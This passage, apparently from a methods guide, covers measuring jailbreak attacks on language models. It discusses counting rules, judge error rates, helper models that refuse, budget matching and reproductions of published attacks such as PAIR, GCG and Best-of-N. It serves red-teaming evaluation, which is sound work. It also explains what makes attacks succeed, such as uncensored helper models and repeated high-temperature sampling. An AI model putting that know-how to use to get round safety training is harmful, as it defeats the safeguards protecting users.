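A tester can detect a loop that ends too early by counting calls. To make the counts exact, the tester replaces the real target with a short script that gives prepared answers, and the judge with a rule that recognises those answers. For an attack that allows 20 rewrites and stops at its first success, four scripts cover most of the faults.

| Scripted target | Correct behaviour | Fault it exposes |
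|---|---|---|
| Refuses every time | 20 calls, then a failure | Loop ends early |
| Complies only on attempt 3 | 3 calls, and the third prompt returned | Wrong attempt judged or saved |
| Complies only on attempt 20 | 20 calls, then a success | Last attempt never judged |
| Times out on attempt 2 | A retry or a recorded error | Delivery failure counted as a refusal |

This test takes seconds and costs nothing because no language model runs. A fifth script can put an unusual word in each refusal, so the tester can check that the word appears in the next request to the helper model. This catches a rewriting loop that fails to pass the target's answers to the helper model.

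For real runs, the expected counts come from the paper's settings. Beyer and colleagues calculate that PAIR makes up to 60 calls each to the target, helper and scoring models per request. GCG's 500 steps of 512 queries come to 256,000 queries, and Gray Swan AI's default of 250 steps halves that. A filter that discards candidates before the model runs will lower the count further, so a low count needs an explanation but isn't always a fault. The next section covers how to compare attacks that use different budgets.

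### Helper models that refuse

Safety training makes many models refuse to write attacks. According to *ATTCK-R*, reproducible red teaming depends on whether a compliant model happens to be available.

*SoK* shows how much the choice of helper model can matter. It ran ABJ, one of the attacks Fang and colleagues audited by hand, on Qwen3-8B with 100 requests and changed only the helper model.

| Helper model | ASR | Helper refused | ASR when the helper did not refuse |
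|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 12% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 14% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 0% | 27% |

Every refusal by the helper counted as a failed attack, even though the target hadn't resisted anything. The tester can measure how often the helper fails, without using a target, by running the helper on every base request and counting refusals, empty answers and broken formats. The tool should report these failures separately from refusals by the target.

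Refusals account for only part of the gap, because Vicuna, an old and fairly weak model, did better than GPT-5.2 even on the requests that GPT-5.2 accepted. GPT-5.2 may have written milder attacks without refusing openly, but we can't tell from the success rates.

### When the helper model changes

When a provider retires a helper model, a port of the attack needs a substitute. Fang and colleagues' port of ABJ uses a new helper. *SoK* used a different implementation of ABJ, but its results make it hard to assume, without a test, that this change is minor.

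Two helpers with similar success rates may succeed on different requests, so they aren't necessarily interchangeable. In *SoK*, the success rates of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 were only 2 points apart, but only 18 requests succeeded with both. Taking the best result for each request from all four helpers would have raised the success rate to 88%. The tester should therefore run the old and new helpers on the same requests while the old one is still available and compare the results request by request.

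The helper's general ability also affects attack success. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of helper and target with four attacks, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). They first fine-tuned the helpers not to refuse, which separates ability from willingness. A helper's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the helper.

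They define the capability gap as logit(helper's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Their median fit across targets is:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the helper and the target both score 60%, the gap is zero and the formula predicts a success rate of 31%. If a port falls back on a helper that scores 40%, the prediction drops to 10%. This is a rough guide, since the curve varies between targets and some early Llama models didn't fit it. It also describes the best of the four attacks with up to 25 attempts. Still, it shows that silently changing the default helper could remove two thirds of an attack's successes. Even an unchanged helper will look weaker as the targets improve.

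Vicuna's lead in *SoK* doesn't contradict this. The helper models in that paper kept their safety training, so a more capable model could still be a worse attacker. Anyone choosing a replacement has to check both its capability and its safety training.

Panfilov and colleagues also varied the model that scores attempts during a PAIR attack. A better scorer picked better prompts, so the top-ranked prompt succeeded more often. The scorer made almost no difference when they counted a success on any of 25 attempts. A weak scorer therefore does the most harm in a port that submits only the top-ranked attempt.

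The simplest protection is to pin the helper model to an exact version, record the model name that the provider returns with each answer, and stop the run if that name changes. A tool that silently falls back on another model can produce two very different success rates from the same code.

### Drift away from the base request

A capable helper model that doesn't refuse may still write an attack prompt for something other than the base request. *SoK* had the same judge score the saved answers from its ABJ runs twice. Depending on the helper, the judge marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful when given the attack prompt, but only 3% to 18% when given the base request.

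*SoK* treats the gap mainly as a sign that the judge is sensitive to what it is shown. Drift is another possible cause, because an answer can fulfil a rewritten request without fulfilling the original. The two causes need different remedies, and the only way to tell them apart is to read some of the answers.

To test for drift directly, the tester shows the rewritten prompt to a person or model and asks what the prompt is meant to obtain. A second reader compares the answer with the base request. The first reader should not have seen the base request, or they will tend to find it in the rewrite. An automatic score for similar wording is a poor substitute, since a good disguise changes the wording on purpose. When an attack uses many rewrites, late attempts are worth testing as well as the first, because each rewrite may move a little further from the base request.

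### Seeded replays

A random seed makes a program's random choices repeatable. An attack run twice with the same seed and settings should generate the same prompts. Gray Swan AI's code sets no seed by default, so two runs with the same settings may generate different prompts.

According to *SoK*, exact replay is possible for local models if the hardware and software stay the same, but not for hosted models, which providers can change at any time. The tester can instead record the answers from the helper and the target and replay them to the attack code. Any difference in the prompts must then come from the code or its settings.

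*AdversariaLLM* notes that certain chat templates insert the current date, so the same run sends different tokens on another day. The toolbox stores every token ID it passes to the model, which makes such changes easy to find. A matching replay shows only that the code is repeatable, since a loop that wrongly stops after one attempt every time will also produce matching replays.

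## Counting successes in a way that can be compared

Even if a port generates the right prompts every time, its success rate may not be comparable with others. Six choices besides the attack itself affect the rate, and all six must match for a fair comparison.

| Choice | What to record | How a mismatch misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Base requests | The exact list | One list includes requests that the target would answer without any attack |
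| Target settings | Model version, system message, temperature, answer length | A higher temperature makes answers vary more, which helps an attack that makes many attempts |
| Attempts | The maximum number of responses per request | Fifty attempts beat one, even if the attack is no better |
| Stopping rule | What ends the search | A lenient judge inside the attack ends the search on a useless answer |
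| Selection rule | Which responses the final judge sees | One tool counts any success, another scores only the last response |
| Judge | Model, instructions and threshold | One judge accepts anything that isn't a refusal, another requires useful detail |

A comparison of attacks can be misleading if some of the test requests don't clearly violate a policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests that Chu and colleagues used in a large comparison of jailbreaks. Some, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, break no provider's policy on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activity, they found that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

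The stopping rule is easy to overlook, but it can lower the measured success rate even when the rewriting code and the final judge both work. This happens when a rewriting loop stops as soon as its own lenient judge labels a response a success, and a stricter judge then scores that response. Each false positive from the lenient judge ends the search on a failed response while attempts remain.

Studies that use different judges often also use different rules for selecting which responses count. When Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges, the keyword judge counted a success if any response contained no refusal phrase. The second judge scored one response picked by a separate model, and the third scored every response and kept the highest score. Some of the disagreement between the judges may therefore come from the selection rules. Judges can be compared fairly only when they score the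 same saved responses.

### What a success rate estimates

Few readers care about one particular list of 100 requests. They want to know how often an attack would work on requests of that kind, or how safe a system is. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat a measured success rate as an estimate of a quantity that a threat model defines. Their threat model has three parts: a criterion s for what counts as success, a distribution D of the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access. For one attempt at each request, the quantity is

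a = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

As before, P is the base request, τ is the attack's transformation and L is the target. Nobody can observe s directly or test every request in D, so the judge J stands in for s and the list of base requests stands in for D.

A comparison of two success rates can fail because the rates estimate different quantities or because one of them estimates its quantity badly. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

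Using more requests reduces sampling error, which is often large. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58% for the true success rate.

### One response against the best of 392

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues comes from a 2023 paper that introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings, such as temperature. The paper reported that the attack had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient attack, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

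The two figures came from different counting rules. GCG ran for 500 steps on each request, and the judge then scored a single response. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge to score. When Chouldechova and colleagues let the judge choose among the responses, the rate rose only modestly, so the attack's score is close to a best-of-392 rate.

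If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.01 and k = 392, that is 98%.

| Chance per attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

A fairer test would have allowed GCG 392 attempts as well, using the suffixes it had produced along the way.

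Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the sampling settings mattered by themselves. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at every setting except the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

A hypothetical example shows how raising the temperature can increase the best-of-49 success rate without changing the single-response rate. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. Both rates are then 20%. At a higher temperature, the same 20 requests succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 94%.

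The same name can refer to different counting rules. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attempt works. The paper on GPTFuzzer, an attack that mutates templates, uses it for the success rate of the single best template across all requests. If ten templates each break a different tenth of the requests, the first rule gives 100% and the second gives 10%. If the attacker chose the best template on the same requests that produced the reported rate, the template may have done well on them by chance and may do worse on new ones.

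### Repeated sampling as a baseline

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks with plain requests. They allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but sent each plain request only once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, they reported a success rate of 31% for the plain requests and 88% for the best jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. They got a success rate of 83%, while most of the jailbreaks had scored below 60%.

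The 83% is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is, because many of those requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so the five-point gap between the 83% and the best jailbreak is only approximate. But the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests, also with many attempts, and most of them scored too far below 83% for the gap to be dismissed.

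Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, all three of their judges gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 responses per request, the judges gave 100%, 80% and 50%, and one person's informal reading gave about 42%. Some answers that a judge accepted were incoherent text containing words from the request. The large rise still suggests that a model that refuses once may comply later, as happened when testers in the US government test repeated their attacks 25 times.

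These results lead to a simple rule: an attack has to beat plain requests that get the same number of responses, from the same target settings, under the same judge. Let A_k be the attack's best-of-k rate and B_k the rate for plain requests. The usual comparison with a single plain attempt then splits into two parts:

A_k − B_1 = (A_k − B_k) + (B_k − B_1)

Only the part of the gain that comes from the jailbreak, rather than from repeating the request, measures the attack. For Llama 2 7B Chat, ignoring the difference in judges, the best jailbreak accounts for 5 points of the 57-point gain and repetition for the other 52.

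Comparing a port with this baseline catches a fault that a high success rate would hide. If a bug made the generator send every base request unchanged, 50 attempts at a high temperature could still produce a success rate of 83%. The check needs a target that sometimes complies, because the baseline and the broken port would both score near zero on a target that always refuses. A port that only matches the baseline may be broken, or it may be a faithful copy of a weak technique.

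Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a harder baseline, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the characters of the request before each attempt. There is little reason to use a complicated attack that can't beat Best-of-N at the same budget.

### Matching the budget

Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. For example, one can compare how often two attacks succeed with 50 responses, or how many responses each needs to reach a 50% success rate. If the attacks differ in both budget and success rate, the comparison is usually uninformative unless one attack is better on both.

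Equal numbers of responses don't always mean equal effort. GCG uses hundreds of thousands of model evaluations on one request and may then need only a single response, while repeated sampling needs no preparation but many responses. Which kind of effort matters depends on the attacker. A provider may notice hundreds of nearly identical requests, but an attacker with a private copy of a model can run a gradient search on it unseen. A report should therefore list the number of target-model responses, the number of helper-model calls and the computing time separately.

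A change of budget can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a rewriting attack five searches of up to five rounds each, and gave DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, one response. Rewriting led by 64% to 32%. When they allowed both attacks at most five responses, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. This change cut rewriting from five starting points to one and from a maximum of 25 responses to five, so the experiment can't show which cut lowered its success rate. A port of such an attack that silently drops the restarts could reduce its success rate by as much.

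Multi-turn attacks have more kinds of budget. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five multi-turn attacks in *MT-JailBench* after fixing the number of turns, retries, exchanges with the target and sampled strategies. The ranking changed substantially, and some attacks lost much of their advantage. They also found that sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could do about as well as more elaborate methods that invent new strategies.

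A curve of success against budget avoids the need to pick one number. For attempts that don't depend on each other, the tester can calculate the curve from saved responses. If c of the n responses to a request are successes, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 50 responses, the best-of-10 chance is 36%. Averaging these chances over all requests gives the best-of-10 rate without another run.

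The formula doesn't work for a rewriting loop, because later attempts depend on earlier ones. If a single loop stops at its first success, the log should record which attempt succeeded, so that the tester can count the requests on which the loop succeeded within 5, 10 or 20 attempts. This assumes that the loop would have made the same early attempts under a smaller limit. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that without records of individual attempts, it is often impossible to repair a comparison afterwards.

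### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose the true success rate is a. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. Real successes make up a share a of the responses, and the judge accepts TPR × a of the total from them. Failures make up the other 1 − a and contribute FPR × (1 − a). The expected measured rate is the sum:

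expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true rate of 0.50. The judge is right about 80% of the time on each system but makes different kinds of mistakes, so it scores one at 0.60 and the other at 0.46. These figures imply a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 for the first system, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the second. Using the same judge for both systems therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if it is equally accurate on each.

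Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance but rarely made this error on other models. In the same study, switching from a rule-based judge to a ChatGPT judge reversed the order of two models by attack success rate, which rose from 24% to 64% on Claude Haiku and fell from 40% to 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.27 million responses. The measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, even though all the models in the second comparison derived from Mistral 7B.

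An attack that makes many attempts has more chances to benefit from a judge's errors than one that submits a single response. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, an attack that makes 50 attempts would have a measured success rate of 39% against a target that never complies. This advantage remains even though real errors are less evenly spread, because judges rarely misread a plain refusal and often misread garbled text.

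### Correcting the measured rate

If the TPR and FPR are known, the formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and the measured success rate is 0.30, the estimated true success rate is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25. At that rate, 250 of 1,000 responses are real successes, and the judge accepts 225 of them. It also accepts 75 of the 750 failures, which brings the total to 300.

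The correction is least useful for low rates, which most need explaining. *ATTCK-R* checked its judge against human labels on 279 responses. The judge accepted 104 of 122 violations and 15 of 157 harmless responses, which gives a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 9.6%. If this judge measured a rate of 30%, the corrected rate would be 27%, but a measured rate of 3% would give a negative estimate. A negative estimate means that the error rates don't apply to the new data, or that random variation is too large for the estimate to be meaningful.

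The error rates are uncertain too. Fifteen mistakes in 157 are compatible with an FPR of roughly 6% to 15%. Over that range, a measured rate of 30% corrects to between 21% and 30%, before allowing for uncertainty in the TPR or the choice of requests. When the TPR and FPR are close, the denominator is small, so even small errors in either rate change the estimate a lot.

Correcting a success rate with the judge's error rates from another attack or target can make it less accurate. Error rates for single responses are also unsuitable for correcting a best-of-k result. With a false positive rate of 0.1 per response and ten independent attempts per request, the judge would record a false success on about 65% of the requests that never really succeed. To correct a best-of-k rate, the tester needs error rates for whole requests, measured after applying the selection rule to all the responses.

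*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead corrects the measured rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are real successes. In the example above, the precision is 225 out of 300, or 0.75, so the corrected rate is 0.225. This is lower than the true rate of 0.25 because it leaves out the successes the judge missed.

In the same study, people labeled 6,642 responses that one judge had already accepted as successful attacks, and rated 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. In one comparison of five attacks, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after correcting for the judge's precision. Best-of-N could make up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it had many chances to produce a response that the judge wrongly accepted.

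That correction may be too harsh on requests with several accepted responses, since only one of them has to be a real success. The study recommends collecting several accepted responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, because each additional one raises the chance that at least one is real.

### Useless answers and refusal keywords

Many early jailbreak papers counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. In 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* re-examined an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, for which an earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate on GPT-4. The full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The study also had five people rate each of 1,361 responses from various attacks. A judge that searched for refusal phrases scored responses an average of 0.48 higher than people did on a scale from 0 to 1.

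The study's own judge, StrongREJECT, first asks whether the response refuses. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, and converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content. The average difference between these scores and the human ratings was only 0.01.

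To find out why attacks produced useless answers, the study applied 37 of them to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without an attack, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The attacks that most often avoided refusals on safety-trained models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A keyword judge can therefore rank an attack highly even when its disguise leaves the target unable to give a useful answer.

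Keyword judges remained common. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) surveyed 37 jailbreak studies since 2022. Its table shows that at least 16 used refusal keywords, sometimes alongside another judge. At least 23 took requests from AdvBench, where 24 of the 520 requests ask how to make a bomb.

Huang and colleagues wrote a checklist for each of 200 harmful questions, naming the facts and steps that a useful answer would contain. A language model checked which items appeared in the response. For attacks that needed no access to the target's weights, scoring by refusal keywords ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order from scoring by checklist.

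They also measured how often different judges accepted failed responses of particular kinds.

| Kind of failed response | Refusal keywords | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to comply, then refuses | 8% | 31% | 22% | 6% |
| Gives only general advice | 36% | 13% | 25% | 9% |
| Rephrases the request | 88% | 64% | 17% | 5% |
| Garbled text | 74% | 36% | 11% | 4% |
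| Misunderstands the request | 73% | 22% | 39% | 7% |

A language model sorted the responses into these groups, and a few contained some harmful information, so the percentages are approximate false-positive rates. The pattern still matters for comparing attacks, because an attack that scrambles the request will produce more garbled or rephrased answers than one that uses polite arguments, and some judges will count those answers as successes.

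The original papers reported success rates above 90% for some of the attacks, while the best of the ten that Huang and colleagues tested averaged about 30%. Lenient judges may explain much of that gap, but the two figures also measure different things. Huang and colleagues' figure is the average share of checklist items that the responses contained, so 30% could mean that three answers in ten were complete or that every answer was 30% complete. The questions and targets also differed.

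The checklist also reduced the variance between judge models' scores by at least 76%. Some of that reduction is expected, because an average of several small decisions varies less than a single yes-or-no decision.

### Choosing a judge

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES, which divides a request into smaller questions and scores each separately, agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% and 95.2% of responses. Its false-positive rates were 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second on both sets. Five of the judges used the same underlying model, so the results mainly compare their methods.

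A poor judge can still have high accuracy when successes are rare. In the second set, people labelled only 73 of 330 responses as successes, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge had an accuracy of 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the responses it accepted were real successes.

These results seem to conflict with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which found four judges to be little better than chance. The results probably differ because the judges were tested on different kinds of responses. That study used only responses that another judge had already counted as successes, and balanced them so that half were harmful. This removed the easy refusals and left many responses that at least one judge had misclassified. Its results describe how judges handle doubtful successes, while Mu's first set is closer to the mixture that a tool usually produces.

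Taking a vote among several judges does not reliably correct their errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. The judge that scores the final results should be different from any judge that guides the attack. Otherwise, the search can find answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, and those answers will be counted as successes.

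### Validating the judge for each attack and target

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. The check should cover each combination of attack and target, since a judge can score responses to an attack accurately for one model and poorly for another. Nguyen and colleagues add that a judge should be checked again when its underlying model changes, even if the scoring instructions stay the same.

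1. Write down what counts as success, including how to treat partial answers, wrong instructions and harmful text that doesn't answer the request.
2. Draw random samples from the responses that the judge accepted and from those it rejected.
3. Give two people the base requests and the responses, without the judge's verdicts or the name of the attack.
4. Have them label the responses separately and settle their disagreements.
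5. Calculate the judge's errors, allowing for the size of each group in the full run.

The last step is easy to get wrong. Suppose the judge accepted 30% of the responses from an attack that makes one attempt at each request. The readers label 50 accepted responses and find 38 real successes, or 76%. They also label 50 rejected responses and find two successes, or 4%. The estimated true rate is

0.30 × 0.76 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.256

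The corresponding TPR is 0.228 / 0.256, or 89%, and the FPR is 0.072 / 0.744, or about 10%.

Pooling the 100 labels is misleading because half of them are for accepted responses, which make up only 30% of the run. The pooled labels show 38 of 40 successes accepted and 12 of 60 failures accepted, which gives a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20%. With those rates, the correction formula would turn 30% into 13%.

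When the measured success rate is low, readers should spend most of their time on the rejected responses. Suppose a tool reports a 3% rate and readers find no successes among 50 rejected responses. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of all rejected responses could still be successes, so the true rate could be near 9%. With 300 rejected responses read and still no successes, that 6% limit falls to about 1%.

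Readers also disagree. The two experts who labelled 700 responses for Huang and colleagues disagreed on 7% of them. If readers often disagree about one attack's answers, the success criterion is probably too vague, and a better judge model won't fix that.

When an attack makes many attempts at each request, the readers should label each request as a whole. They need to see every response the judge accepted and a sample of those it rejected. If the judge marked a request as a failure, the sample should include late attempts as well as early ones, because a success counts the same on any attempt.

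## Comparing results with the original implementation and paper

Once the judge and the counting rule are settled, a reviewer can compare a port's results with those of the original attack in two ways. The reviewer can run the port and the reference implementation on the same requests, against the same target, with the same judge, or run the port under the paper's settings and compare its success rate with the published one.

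When the port and the original run side by side, only the attack code differs, so any difference in results too large for chance must come from the code. Agreement is limited evidence that the port is correct, because it may have copied a bug from the original. Comparing the port's result with the published figure tests the code, target, judge and counting rule together, so any of them could be the cause of a mismatch. Fang and colleagues make this point in their slides, describing a success rate as a function of the dataset, model, judge and protocol.

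Running the original code again connects the two comparisons:

port − paper = (port − original code today) + (original code today − paper)

Suppose the paper reports 68%, the port scores 88%, and the original code scores 85% when the reviewer runs it today. The port accounts for only 3 points of the 20-point gap between its score and the paper's, and the other 17 come from chance or from changes in the target, judge or settings.

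The published figure may also be wrong. According to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, jailbreak developers substantially exaggerate how well their attacks work, perhaps more often than not. If a paper's figure is exaggerated, a faithful port of the attack should score lower.

### Matching the paper's settings

For each of their 30 ports, Fang and colleagues picked one setting from the paper's main results, usually the one with the newest GPT model. They then matched the requests, target, attack parameters and judge as closely as they could. When the original judge was unavailable or impractical, they used GPT-4o. Three of the papers used human judges, so for those the paper's success rate and the port's come from different kinds of judge.

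Differences in how a port and a paper count failed calls are easy to overlook, but they can change the success rate even when the attacks are identical. Fang and colleagues' tool leaves a request out of the success rate if a call to a language model fails. In *CIPHER*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to reproduce 11 attacks on text-to-image models, and their common benchmark counts timeouts and other call errors as unsuccessful attacks. Both rules are defensible, but with 70 successes, 20 refusals and 10 errors, the first gives a success rate of 78% and the second gives 70%.

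### Thirty reproductions

The agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* built 22 of the 30 ports with access to released code and the other 8 from the original papers' text alone. Fang and colleagues compared each port's result with the published figure and ran original code only for a few spot checks. They report a mean gap (port minus paper) of +0.26 percentage points, a mean absolute gap of 5.7 points, and individual gaps from −16 to +20 points.

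Three of the printed gaps don't match the success rates beside them. QueryAttack's rates of 82.2% and 84.0% give a gap of +1.8, but the table has +1.2. For RTS-Attack, which hides the request in a crime report, the rates give −4.2, but the table has −2.2. For TrojFill, the rates give −9.5, but the table has −6.3. Recomputing all 30 gaps from the rates gives the reported mean of +0.26, but a mean absolute gap of 5.9 rather than the reported 5.7. The 5.7 comes from the printed gaps, which would have a mean of +0.41. The errors are small, but a reviewer should recompute differences before relying on them.

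Six ports missed their papers by more than 10 points.

| Attack | Paper | Port | Gap | Released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 | yes |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 | yes |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 | yes |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 | yes |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 | no |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 | yes |

The mean gap is close to zero because overshoots and shortfalls cancel. Of the 30 ports, 14 scored above their papers, 14 scored below and 2 scored exactly the same, but 12 differed from their papers by more than 5 points.

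The mean is also near zero because two groups of ports differed from their papers in opposite directions. The 22 built with released code scored an average of 2.0 points above their papers' results, while the 8 built from text alone scored an average of 4.5 points below. The ports built with code were slightly further from their papers' results, with a mean absolute gap of 6.2 points compared with 5.2 for the others.

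Sheng and colleagues got a different result for images. Their mean absolute gap was 1.4 points for the seven attacks with public code and 6.6 for the four without. Both comparisons use different attacks in each group, so neither isolates the effect of having the code.

### Text alone and text with code

In a more direct test, Fang and colleagues had the agents build the same five attacks from text alone and from text and code. The average success rate was 66.5% with text alone and 86.3% with both. The average in the original papers was 77.0%.

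Each text-only rate in the table below is the attack's rate in the main results minus its reported gain. The column averages are within about a point of the reported means.

| Attack | Paper | Text alone | Text and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |

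Access to the code made all five ports stronger, but the text-only version was closer to the published figure for every attack except GTA. Reviewers would therefore draw different conclusions from this test depending on whether they want a strong attack or an accurate copy.

Fang and colleagues attribute the gains to details that the papers leave out, such as default values, longer descriptions of the role the target should play, and strict output formats. These details matter most for attacks with a lot of supporting code. GTA gained 48.6 points, while EquaCode, which fills a template with equations and code, gained 5.3.

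The average gain of about 20 points probably overstates how much having the code helps with a typical attack. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks because their ports, built with the code, had exceeded the papers' reported results by the most. Some of those high scores were probably due to luck, which would inflate the measured benefit of having the code.

### Repairing ports that fall short

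When a port scored more than 10 points below the score reported in its paper, Fang and colleagues had another agent look for the cause by comparing the port with the plan and any released code. The agent listed the differences most likely to matter and patched the port. Five of the six attacks that went through this step improved, and the mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. The main results mark six ports as repaired, but the final gaps reported there average −5.7 points, which doesn't quite match the −7.6.

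The sixth attack was ISA, which rewords a request to hide its intent. The agent found that the port's core logic already matched the original's. Fang and colleagues suspect that the two versions differ in message formatting, answer-length limits and how one rewriting step passes text to the next.

Some of the improvement would have happened without any repair. A port can fall below the −10 threshold partly by chance, and such a port will usually score higher when run again. The pipeline also keeps the new version whenever it scores at least as high as the old one, even if the new score is far above the paper's.

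Only shortfalls trigger a repair, so repairs raise the overall mean. If the six repaired ports had stayed at −16.2, the mean gap for all 30 would have been about −1.8. SATA-MLM never went through the repair step, although its result was further from its paper's than ISA's was.

Sheng and colleagues have a better rule. A large gap in either direction triggers their repair step, and the pipeline keeps the repaired version only if its gap is no larger than before. The repair may fix engineering faults, such as timeouts that silently drop requests, but may not change the attack's algorithm or tune its settings to match the paper. Adjusting the temperature until a port reaches the published 68% would show only that some temperature gives 68%.

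Even this rule favours runs that come close to the published figure by chance. The remedy is to freeze the code after the last repair, run it once more, and report that result whatever it is.

### Ports that beat the paper

A port whose results are much better than the paper's needs as much investigation as one whose results are worse. The port may have changed the technique, as the SATA-MLM port did with its stronger retries. The judge may be more lenient than the original, the target may have become easier to attack, or the port may leave failed calls out of the total.

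The overshoot on SATA-ELP, a sister attack of SATA-MLM, probably has more than one cause. The version built from text alone also exceeded the paper's result, by 6.3 points, so copying the released code can't explain all of it. A lenient judge, a change in the target, or chance could explain some of it.

If a port scores higher than the paper reports, the reviewer should first read some of the attacks counted as successful to confirm that they worked, and then run the original code on the same target. If the original code scores as high as the port, the difference from the paper probably comes from the target, judge or settings. If it scores about what the paper reports, the reviewer can switch off the port's additions one at a time to see which of them raises the rate.

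A useful addition to the published technique is worth keeping, but it should be off by default or have a different name. Otherwise, anyone who uses the tool to rank published techniques will credit the technique with an improvement made by the person who ported it.

### How far apart two faithful runs can be

Two runs of the same attack will rarely give exactly the same success rate. If both have a true rate of p and each covers n independent requests, the difference between them will fall within this margin about 95% of the time:

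margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For a success rate of 80% and 50 requests, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.32 / 50), or about 16 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 490 requests in each run.

| Requests per run | Margin at 50% success | Margin at 80% | Margin at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 16 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 11 points | 6 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 8 points | 4 points |
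| 520 | 6 points | 5 points | 3 points |

The last row uses the size of AdvBench, the most common source of requests in these papers. The margins for the small samples are rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, warns that the usual statistical approximation behind such formulas tends to understate uncertainty with fewer than a few hundred data points.

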